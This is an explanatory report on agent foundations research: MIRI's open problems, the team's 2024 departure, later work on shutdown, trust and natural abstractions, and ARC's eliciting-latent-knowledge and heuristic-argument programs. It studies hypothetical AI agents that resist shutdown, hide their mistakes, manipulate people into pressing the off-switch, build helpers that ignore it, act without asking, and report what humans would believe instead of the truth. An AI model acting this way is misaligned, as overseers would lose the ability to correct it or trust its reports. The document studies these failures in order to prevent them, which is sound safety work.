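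The obvious design for a shutdown button gives the agent one goal until someone presses the button and another, shutting down safely, afterward. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from doing its job and 4 from shutting down. It gains 6 points by keeping people away from the button, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, the agent gains by alarming people until they press it. Removing both incentives would require the two numbers to match exactly, but they change whenever the agent's prospects change.

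Armstrong had proposed a way to keep them matched, known as utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent gets a payment equal to what it expected to lose:

score after a press = shutdown score + (expected job score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone presses)

In the example, the compensation is 6 points, so the agent expects 10 points either way. It no longer has a direct reason to try to influence whether the button is pressed, but the design fails in other ways.

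The agent is indifferent to whether the shutdown button works. Suppose it can build a helper that ignores the button, and this takes slightly fewer resources than building one that obeys. If the button is pressed, the helper keeps running, which lowers the agent's shutdown score. But the agent's compensation grows by the same amount, so its total score stays the same, and it builds the helper that takes fewer resources. For the same reason, it won't use any resources to repair the button.

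The compensating reward also gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed when its job fails. The agent's total expected score equals its expected job score in the cases where nobody presses the button. Suppose the job succeeds half the time, for 10 points, and fails half the time, for none. If the agent doesn't interfere, it expects 5. If it can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the job fails, the only cases without a press are successes, and its expected score rises to 10. Designers can remove this incentive by calculating the compensating reward as if the button were disconnected, but then the agent plans as though nobody could ever switch it off, and it still has no reason to build obedient helpers.

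Soares and his colleagues concluded that none of the proposed scoring rules had met all their conditions. This did not prove that the conditions conflict, but nobody had shown that an agent could meet them all at once.

Demski and Garrabrant found the same pattern when a system has to learn its goal from people. If programmers press a button to reward an agent, a clever agent will try to take control of the button. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should instead judge each plan by its present estimate of what people want, so a plan to seize the button scores badly. But such an agent might still give people a drug that makes them want only the drug, because their wishes would then be easy to satisfy.

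### Goals, measures and hidden optimizers

The team had less to show on the last two problems. Ontology identification becomes a problem when an agent improves its model of the world. Suppose its designers asked for diamonds and defined them as arrangements of carbon atoms. If the agent later adopts a physics without atoms as basic objects, it needs some way to identify diamonds in the new model. People manage this easily, since learning about quarks doesn't stop anyone from caring about their family. Demski and Garrabrant suggested this is because human values refer to everyday objects rather than particles, but they had no formal account of how an agent should move between the two levels.

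A related worry is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes for it. MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed a partial remedy in 2015, the quantilizer. It picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a set its designers trust, rather than taking the highest-scoring action. If the measure is off by at most c on average across the whole set, it overstates the value of the chosen action by at most c ÷ f on average. With an error of 0.1 and the top 1 percent of actions, the limit is 10. The designers still need a trusted set and an estimate of the error. Quantilizers don't solve the tiling problem either, because a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

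The problem of subsystem alignment is that developers who search a large enough space of programs may select one that pursues a goal of its own, and that goal only has to match theirs on the cases they tested. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of evolution, which selected people for reproduction, though people want many other things.

Testing alone can't rule this out in the worst case. Suppose a safe program is one that prints 1 forever, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among programs of a given length, both the longest and the average wait before a 0 grow faster than any computable function of the length, so no testing schedule that anyone could calculate would be long enough. The argument assumes that the code is unreadable and that the search can reach any program. Neither has to hold for a real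 AI model, but researchers can only partly read today's models.

### How MIRI moved away

MIRI moved away from agent foundations over seven years, starting in 2017 with an engineering-heavy program that displaced it. MIRI also adopted a policy of keeping results private by default, because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI. In December 2020 Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 program had largely failed and gave up on it, but neither that program nor agent foundations regained its former priority.

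When MIRI announced in October 2023 that Malo Bourgon would become chief executive, it said technical research was "no longer our top priority". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI's leaders explained that technical progress had been very slow, including at MIRI, and that most of the field was working on topics that avoided the central difficulties. After ChatGPT, they had also been surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the risk of extinction.

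MIRI's expectations about timing also mattered. In a fall 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had also come to believe that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. One staff member, who dissented in a footnote, thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

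MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* announced on June 14 that the agent foundations team was leaving. MIRI's leaders had considered hosting the team with separate funding or giving it a different focus. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work", and its only objection was the time the research would take. It gave no technical argument against any of the problems the team worked on. When a reader on LessWrong asked for a postmortem of the research, nobody from MIRI replied.

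A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. Late in 2024, MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million that year, well below its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, and to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It wrote that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

Demski described the change from the team's side in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on August 8, 2024. He had been out of work for a little over a month, had no grant yet, and had opened a page for small monthly donations. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone to the decision process and then to applying for grants and jobs. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same work, so he planned to continue with agent foundations, especially tiling.

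He gave two reasons for that choice. He wanted to find conditions under which AI systems would want to preserve their own safety when they modify themselves, and to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He thought an agent only had to preserve the properties that matter for safety.

Demski also said that secretive research at MIRI had left him burned out. He never knew what was supposed to happen if the researchers found something good enough. He thought secrecy had slowed the work by cutting it off from feedback, though others at MIRI disagreed. Because of the secrecy, outside researchers could build only on what the team had published.

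The team left without a common plan. The LessWrong commenter who was helping to look for a sponsor had first drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but after talking to the team's members decided that they would be better off in an institution that believed in their work. The members hadn't yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

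### What was unfinished in mid-2024

1. Logical uncertainty: a method with logical induction's guarantees that runs in a practical amount of time, with a known limit on how long the guarantees take to apply.
2. Learning in a world too big to model: guarantees for an agent when none of the hypotheses it can represent is true.
3. Counterfactuals: a general account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" that gets the five-and-ten problem and the security guard case right.
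4. Updateless decisions: a version of Dai's theory for agents that can't foresee every situation.
5. Tiling: conditions under which an agent that seeks the best result, and not only a good enough one, can trust a smarter successor.
6. Corrigibility: a design that meets all the shutdown conditions, including obedience in the agents it builds, or a proof that no design can.
7. Ontology identification: a method for carrying a goal over from one picture of the world to a better one.
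8. Subsystem alignment: a way to search for capable systems without producing hidden optimizers, or to recognize one before anyone uses it.

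## Who has worked on agent foundations since MIRI closed its team

Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat left MIRI with the agent foundations team in June 2024, and all three have published on the subject since. No new organization employs them as a team. Most of the other people working on MIRI's open problems, such as Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had started before the team closed.

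### The former MIRI researchers

In August 2024 Demski had no grant, only a page for monthly donations. A reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* warned him that he would need hundreds of donors at his highest monthly tier to earn a salary. Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), and in January 2026 he began raising money for 2027. In spring 2025 he mentored four people at AI Safety Camp, a training program, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-wrote his paper *Understanding Trust*. He recorded most of the group's meetings and began posting them almost unedited, a change from the secrecy he had disliked at MIRI.

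*Factored space models* (2024), by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four colleagues, distinguishes quantities that are independent because of how the world is built from quantities that are independent by coincidence. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a light goes on if the coins match. If both coins are fair, seeing the first coin doesn't help predict the light. But if the second coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, seeing heads on the first makes the light 60 percent likely. The paper defines a structural test and proves that two quantities pass it exactly when they are independent for every possible bias of the underlying factors, so the first coin and the light fail. Ordinary causal diagrams handle such cases badly because the coins completely determine the light. Atoms determine everyday objects in much the same way, so the result matters for the problem of carrying a goal from one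 picture of the world to another.

The team has struggled to find a new organization. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied on behalf of several former MIRI researchers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It received relatively little money, according to a comment under the newsletter in which MIRI (2024) announced the team's departure. The commenter expected the researchers to keep applying for funding separately and hoped that someone would start a more structured organization.

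AFFINE has since turned to training. It ran a month-long seminar near Prague in April and May 2026. Food and lodging were free, and the mentors included Demski and Rapoport. The seminar may bring new people into the field, but it doesn't provide salaries for researchers.

### When an agent can trust its successor

Demski still works mainly on tiling, the question of when an agent can trust a smarter version of itself. One reason for hope is an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. On average, a person does at least as well by letting a better-informed later self choose:

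average result of choosing later, with more evidence ≥ best average result of choosing now

Suppose a driver can take a highway or a back road. The highway is 10 minutes faster when it is clear, which is 60 percent of the time, and 10 minutes slower when it is jammed. Choosing the highway today saves two minutes on average. If the driver instead leaves the choice to their later self, who will hear a traffic report and take the highway only when it is clear, the average saving is six minutes. The driver needs to trust how their later self will choose, but doesn't need to predict which road it will be.

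This requires that the later self wants the same thing and reasons well from the evidence, and that the agent's way of choosing doesn't affect the situation it faces. The last condition fails in Demski and Garrabrant's card game, where Alice loses more on average if she decides after looking at her card than if she commits beforehand to never showing it. If Alice could rewrite herself, she would therefore abandon her way of making decisions, so a theory of tiling also needs a theory of decisions.

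*Understanding Trust* treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works and whose effects the agent knows in advance. In *Communication & Trust* (2025), Demski lets the agent believe that any action might disrupt its own computation. For example, a fall on wet stairs could change how a robot thinks, even though the robot isn't rewriting its program. The new assumption better fits an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

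Tiling remains close to a one-person agenda. In its 2025 census, Arb Research names only Demski, lists four outputs, and estimates the effort at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents.

### New attempts at the shutdown problem

Good's inequality also applies to shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered an AI system that is unsure whether people want what it is about to do. If the person at the switch knows what they want and acts on it, they will stop only the bad actions. The system therefore does at least as well by not disabling the switch.

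Two later papers weaken this conclusion. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues let the system know things that the person doesn't. Suppose a software update gains 10 points if its code is sound and loses 12 if it isn't. The person knows only that half of such updates are sound, so they sensibly refuse. A system that has tested the code and found it sound expects 10 points from installing the update and nothing from asking, so it has a reason to install it without asking, even though both want the same outcome. Sven Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), adds that a system might not value learning what people want, or might doubt that it would learn their real preferences.

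MIRI's 2015 proposals gave the agent a score for every outcome, so it could always compare an early shutdown with a late one. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes training agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers six points with a noon shutdown to five points with a noon shutdown, but has no preference between either of these and ten points with an evening shutdown. Having no preference is different from valuing the outcomes equally, because an agent that valued both noon outcomes the same as the evening one would have to value them the same as each other.

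Thornley proves that this condition, together with some others about rational choice, produces an agent that maximizes its expected score while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. A simple rule of this kind, with two possible shutdown times, is:

value of a plan = w₁ × expected score given a noon shutdown + w₂ × expected score given an evening shutdown

The weights w₁ and w₂ are positive and fixed, so no plan can change them. Suppose leaving the button alone gives 6 points with a noon shutdown and 10 with an evening one, and the two are equally likely. Blocking the button lowers the score by one point either way but cuts the chance of a noon shutdown to 1 percent. An ordinary agent expects 8 points from leaving the button alone and almost 9 from blocking it, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares the two plans separately for each shutdown time, 6 points against 5 and 10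 against 9, so it leaves the button alone whatever the weights are. This removes the weakness of the simplest 2015 design, which required its designers to match two rewards exactly.

Other old difficulties remain. An agent that never gives anything up to change its chance of being shut down won't use resources to repair a broken shutdown button, or to make sure that its helpers obey one. The rule above can also reward manipulation, as the 2015 compensation method did. If the agent can get someone to press the button at noon whenever, and only when, the job is failing, its expected evening score rises and its noon score need not fall. To prevent this, designers would have to calculate both scores as if the agent had no influence over which jobs end early.

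Thornley and colleagues had already trained small agents in grid worlds to behave roughly in this way, by cutting the reward of agents that kept choosing the same run length. That result does not establish whether the training would work on a system that makes long-term plans. Another approach in the census, corrigibility as a singular target (CAST), makes accepting correction the system's only goal. The census also lists an output titled *Serious Flaws in CAST*.

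### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds looking at the same world tend to form the same concepts. If that is true, an AI system's concept of a diamond should correspond to a person's, even if the two describe matter differently. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) states conditions that guarantee one agent's concept can be translated into another's.

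Two agents observe two parts of the world, X and Y, and agree on the probability of everything they might observe. Each explains the observations with hidden variables of its own. Alice's variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Anyone who knows it learns nothing more about Y by looking at X, or about X by looking at Y.
- Anyone can work it out from X alone, and also from Y alone.

For example, two students copy the same sentence from a blackboard, and each adds private doodles. The sentence is natural because an observer can learn it from either notebook and, once they know it, one student's doodles give no information about the other's.

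Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural and Bob's meets the first condition, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. When everything is exact, the proof is short:

1. Calculating Alice's variable from X always gives the same answer as calculating it from Y.
2. For someone who knows Bob's variable, X and Y are independent, so the two answers are independent too.
3. Independent answers can always agree only if there is just one possible answer.
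4. Bob's variable therefore fixes Alice's.

Any explanation of why the two notebooks resemble each other must then contain the sentence. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, which matters because few real concepts meet them exactly.

The theorem is an advance on the problem of ontology identification, for which MIRI had no formal account. Its main limitation is that it assumes both agents make the same predictions. In MIRI's example, the agent changes its idea of a diamond because it has discovered better physics, which would usually change its predictions too. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it inside a neural network, and it leaves open whether the things people value are natural in this sense.

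Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) has similar aims. It treats concepts as a way of organizing information so that a reader can answer each question from a small part of it. Demski's *Research Reflections* (2025) calls the paper a mathematical leap forward for Wentworth's program, although Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth on some of the philosophy.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda addresses the problem of an agent whose world is too big for it to model. Most learning theory assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, which is usually not the case for an agent smaller than its world. Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of one. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world precisely and leave the rest open.

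Suppose a light flashes red or green once a day. It is always green on even days, and on odd days a process too complicated for the agent picks the color. The agent has no hypothesis that predicts every flash, but it can use the hypothesis "green on even days, anything on odd days". It then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, assuming the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open. If it can bet a dollar on the color each day at even odds, it bets on green on even days and doesn't bet on odd days.

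Kosoy's group proves regret bounds, which are upper limits on how much an agent loses by having to learn. An agent that knew the pattern of the light from the start could guarantee itself $50 over 100 days. An agent that needs ten even days to become confident makes $40, so its regret is $10. Over 1,000 days its regret is still $10, while the first agent's guarantee rises to $500. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops such bounds for a general class of problems.

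The approach weakens the old assumption but doesn't remove it, because at least one of the agent's sets still has to fit the world. An agent that always assumes the worst may also be too cautious to be useful. Computation is another obstacle, and the one the agenda's government funder asks about.

### Work in universities and companies

Dovetail is a small group founded by Alex Altair, who put its size at about two full-time equivalents in 2024. It studies whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with something inside it that represents the world. Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of this type in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025).

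The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent can pursue sequences of up to n simple goals, and its chance of success on every sequence is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, anyone who can watch the agent choose can recover the environment's probabilities, with an error that shrinks as n grows and δ falls.

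The method infers a probability from the agent's choices between two options. Suppose an action opens a stuck door 30 percent of the time. An observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet either by having the door open at most k times in 100 tries or by having it open more than k times, and the agent's first move commits it to one option. As k increases, a perfect agent switches from "more" to "at most" at about 30, so the observer can infer the probability from where it switches. Even an agent with half the best possible chance of success must switch within about two of the right number, because farther away one option is more than twice as likely to succeed as the other.

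The theorem supports the hope that capable agents have beliefs that researchers could read. But it assumes an environment that is entirely outside the agent and whose states are given in advance. In Demski and Garrabrant's comparison, it applies to Alexei, who plays a video game, but not yet to Emmy, who is part of her world.

Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on one of Emmy's difficulties in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). An agent that learns by weighing hypotheses about other agents needs a list of hypotheses that includes agents like itself, and for decades game theorists could build such lists only in narrow cases. Wyeth and colleagues construct one that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the list. A computer can only approximate this construction.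 Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024, and Taylor formerly worked at MIRI.

Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld's group at Carnegie Mellon University studies cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, two programs earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns $5 and the other earns nothing. Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright 5 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other until a simulated program cooperates outright, after about 20 steps on average. Each program in the chain then copies that choice, so both cooperate. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's program earns only $1.20 on average, compared with the $3 it would earn by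 always cooperating.

Older versions of this idea relied on Löb's theorem, which had blocked self-trust in MIRI's work but here lets two programs prove that they will both cooperate. Simulation is simpler, and it also works in one case where a program's behavior depends on how others read it, as with the security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. Members of the group recently extended the approach to more players and a wider range of games.

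### Who pays for the work

Arb Research's 2025 census has six entries close to MIRI's problems. Together they contain 49 of the roughly 800 links.

| Entry | Outputs | Estimated FTEs | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate | None |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 | None |
| Corrigibility (two entries) | 19 | 1–10 each | None |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 | None |
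| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | Four |

The estimates add up to between 7 and 43 FTEs. The true number is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because Demski, Eisenstat, Wentworth and Thornley's paper each appear in two entries.

All four of Kosoy's funders are large. One is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which started a grant program called the Alignment Project in 2025 with more than £15 million from government and private partners. Its questions for applicants, in *Learning Theory*, cite Kosoy. UK AISI asks for a method of weighing hypotheses that is practical for an agent to compute, with planning and regret calculations whose time grows only polynomially with the length of the hypotheses. It also asks for a proof that an agent can learn the unknown program behind an internal computing channel. That is close to MIRI's problem of logical uncertainty, because the agent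 has to form beliefs about computations it hasn't run. Finally, UK AISI asks whether training can create internal optimizers with their own goals, and whether developers could detect this as it happens. These questions cover parts of three of MIRI's problems: logical uncertainty, worlds too big to model, and subsystem alignment.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Kosoy too, along with work on AI systems whose outputs come with mathematical guarantees. The census editors note that such guarantees would require solving the problem of ontology. ARIA also helps fund the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals on the risks that arise when different people's AI agents interact, described in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants of up to $1 million for one or two years and cites work by Conitzer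 and Oesterheld among the research it builds on. Of MIRI's problems, decision theory is the closest to this call, particularly decision theory for agents that can predict one another.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists AFFINE among the recipients. But Tallinn's stated priorities, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, are mostly constructive uses of AI and legal and practical limits on it, such as liability laws, data center certification and off-switches. A theorist can still win a grant, but none of MIRI's problems is listed among these priorities.

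Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the fourth funder. The other agendas the census lists under its name are mostly empirical work on existing models.

No public figure exists for total spending on agent foundations. For scale, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its work from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI, 2024).

### Convergence, and reasons to doubt it

The 2025 census ends with a passage by Demski, who writes that over ten years in AI safety he had watched research partners drift apart as their tastes diverged. In spring 2025, after giving a talk at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon, he had an unusually productive conversation with Garrabrant. After more discussions with Garrabrant, Eisenstat and another colleague, he felt that "we had arrived at a shared space".

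Demski and Eisenstat both brought papers to that year's ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, and both had based their mathematics on an algebra of random variables. Demski thought Eisenstat's version was better and wanted to restate his own ideas in it. A commenter on *Research Reflections* had noticed that researchers across the field were using the same few tools, including category theory and imprecise probability, but couldn't say what the tools had in common.

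Demski warned that others might not share his impression and said he could see the point of convergence only murkily. He admitted in a footnote that he had not developed Garrabrant's ideas as Garrabrant intended, and that Garrabrant had since explained significant differences. People can use the same mathematics to ask different questions. ILIAD's organizers, one of whom welcomed the post, had started the conference because they already believed the field had more in common than people assumed.

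Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky ended their support for the team because they didn't expect significant results in time. Nothing published since then clearly shows they were wrong. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant had complained that the basic concepts were wrong, and after its 2026 seminar, AFFINE wrote that the field's concepts of mind, life and values were still lacking. The theorems about natural latents and regret are solid, but each covers a simplified part of its problem, and no group has used one to make an actual AI system safer.

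How much this matters depends on how much time is left. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter argued that delaying AI by a year achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research in that year. Another had opposed closing the team, arguing that its research should be ready for when AI systems can help finish it. A MIRI staff member sorted projects into those that would be valuable only if governments halt AI development and those that would be valuable even without a halt. Slow theoretical work looks much better if there is a halt, which MIRI is campaigning for.

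### Verdicts on the unfinished problems

| Problem left in mid-2024 | Later work | Verdict | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty at practical speed | ARC's heuristic arguments; UK AISI's questions | Taken up in changed form | No |
| Learning in a world too big to model | Kosoy's group | Continued | In simplified settings |
| Counterfactuals | Cooperation between programs | Partly taken up | No |
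| Updateless decisions | Demski; Kosoy's group | Partly taken up | No |
| Tiling | Demski and co-authors | Continued | No |
| Corrigibility | Thornley; off-switch games | Continued | No |
| Ontology identification | Wentworth and Lorell; Eisenstat; Garrabrant | Continued | Only for agents that agree on their predictions |
| Subsystem alignment | Tests of deception and scheming; UK AISI's questions | Taken up in changed form | No |

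No problem on the list is completely dormant, but parts of several are. There is no visible work on making logical induction itself run faster, or on finding out how long its good behavior takes to appear. There is also no visible follow-up work on the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent's own proofs lead it to take $5 instead of $10. Corrigibility researchers have studied whether an agent resists shutdown much more than whether the agents it builds would obey. The census tends to miss early and philosophical research, so some work on these questions may exist.

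Recent work on updateless decisions is only weakly connected to earlier work. Diffractor had separated observations that an agent can plan for in advance from those it can only react to, and Demski noticed a similar distinction in his own 2025 paper. This distinction might lead to a version of updateless decision theory for agents that can't foresee everything, but nobody has published one.

Subsystem alignment has attracted the most people, but most of them now test whether existing models scheme or deceive. MIRI wanted a way to search for capable systems without producing hidden goals. UK AISI's questions about training are closer to MIRI's original question.

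Former members of the MIRI team have done most of the work on tiling, and two of them, Eisenstat and Garrabrant, have done some of the work on ontology identification. Kosoy, Wentworth, Conitzer and the DeepMind researchers would probably have done much the same work if MIRI had kept its team. Of the four problems marked "continued", tiling is the most likely to be dropped, because the work depends largely on whether Demski can pay for another year.

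## How ARC moved from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC also worked on ontology identification, one of MIRI's open problems, but treated it as a question about training. It asked how developers could train a model to answer plain questions when the model's picture of the world may be nothing like a person's. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) deliberately limited themselves to this small part of alignment, setting aside agency, corrigibility, counterfactuals and decision theory, which MIRI had been studying. They expected to make more progress by starting from a concrete case.

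### The vault and the two reporters

ARC's example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its main part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system chooses actions that lead to footage they like. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake would then score as well as one that stops a thief.

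Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC wanted a method that would still work if the system could get around any set of sensors. If the predictor is right about the footage that follows tampering, its internal calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. ARC therefore considered adding a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

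Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond and turns it into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
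|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect fake picture | The diamond | It is gone | It is there |

People can label the quiet day and the open theft, but the two reporters give the same answers for both, so they get the same training score and training could produce either one. If people mislabel a few examples, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

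### One proposal and its counterexamples

ARC's researchers tested training strategies on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposed a strategy, and the breaker described a possible model for which it would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's case had to be plausible but didn't have to be likely. In it, the reporter had to give a plainly wrong answer to a simple question even though the model had the information to answer correctly. If the builder couldn't show that the case was implausible, the researchers rejected the strategy.

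An obvious strategy is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the example truthfully. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator uses one of them. The watcher thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the watcher now disagrees with the label, but the direct translator agrees with it.

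The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a tireless watcher who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, because people can understand any trick a person invented. Later, the vault system exploits an effect in the camera's transistors that no one knows about. The tireless watcher would find nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

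The builder can then give the operator AI assistants that do science and explain what they find. The breaker replies that training may pick up some knowledge with far less computing than anyone would need to discover and explain it. ARC wanted a solution that needed only a little more computing than the vault system itself, and the assistants might need much more. The builder finally proposes searching directly for the picture of the world that lets a person make the best predictions. But the best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and a person using it could label only the footage. This is the problem of ontology identification, and Christiano and colleagues had no answer to it.

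As better labels extend what people can recognize, the human simulator improves too. ARC's other approach was to penalize the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on long calculations might favor the translator, because the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole reasoning to answer one question. The breaker replies that the predictor could be so large that finding the relevant parts among trillions might take longer than imitating a person.

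The researchers thought this reply was less conclusive than the earlier ones and did not rule the idea out. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

### What 197 proposals produced

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to submit proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so a prize meant only that ARC needed a new counterexample to rule the proposal out.

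Sam Marks won the first round's largest prize, $20,000, for proposing that a reporter's answers should not jump when the world barely changes, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. A thief might, for example, put a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. On the ninth attempt the camera just catches the movement, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator switches from "gone" to "there", while the direct translator gives nearly the same answers both times.

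ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so honest answers would change sharply too.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI system do a task, since the truth should be more useful than a person's guesses. ARC replied that a reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

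ARC found that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. That suggests the obvious ideas were running out, although all the entrants had started from the same report and published counterexamples. The contest also brought people to the subject. The winners included Abram Demski of MIRI and Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC and is now its vice president of research.

### Estimates that an argument can change

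In November 2022 ARC turned to a question in mathematics. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the observation that mathematicians often reach good estimates by deduction without having a proof. The usual ingredient is a default rule for two events that nobody has any reason to connect:

chance of A and B ≈ chance of A × chance of B

Twin primes, which are primes two apart such as 11 and 13, show how such an estimate changes. The task is to estimate how many pairs start in the 100,000 numbers after one million.

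1. About one number in 13.8 is prime in this range. If x and x + 2 had nothing to do with each other, both would be prime about once in 191 tries. The estimate is 524 pairs.
2. Someone notices that if x is prime, then x + 2 is odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. The estimate rises to 1,048.
3. Someone notices the multiples of 3. Two numbers in three are not multiples of 3, but when x is prime, x + 2 avoids them only half the time. The estimate falls to 786.
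4. The same correction for 5, 7 and all larger primes brings it to about 692.

The result is 32 percent higher than the starting estimate. Every step is ordinary deduction except the assumption that nothing else connects the two numbers, which a new observation could overturn. The same starting rule also predicts 524 pairs of primes that are one apart, but the true count is zero because one number in every such pair is even.

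Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that does this in general, which they called a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess that changes as people add arguments. They listed six properties it should have, including that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, that proofs should count as arguments, and that repeating an argument should change nothing. They knew of no program with all six.

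A new argument doesn't always improve a good estimator's estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either 1 or −1, so the best guess for their total is 0. A proof that one of them is 1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the total is −1, and the valid proof has made the guess worse. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could look for such proofs.

A small electronic circuit shows why this matters for machine learning. It takes three random bits, calculates two intermediate values and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each intermediate value is 1 three times in eight. Treating them as independent gives an estimated chance of outputting 1 of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or 47 percent. But the two values depend on a shared input and usually agree, so the true chance is 25 percent. A neural network is a much larger calculation of this kind, so a method that accounted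 for such dependence could estimate what the network does without running it.

ARC wanted a program that would revise the probability it assigned to an unproved statement the first time it saw a heuristic argument, such as the one for the twin prime conjecture. MIRI's logical induction also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but a logical inductor would learn to trust such arguments only after seeing many of them predict well.

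Later papers refined the list of properties. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), has a chapter on estimates of this kind. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimate is 5 but it predicts that more arguments will on average move the estimate to 7, it should estimate 7 now.

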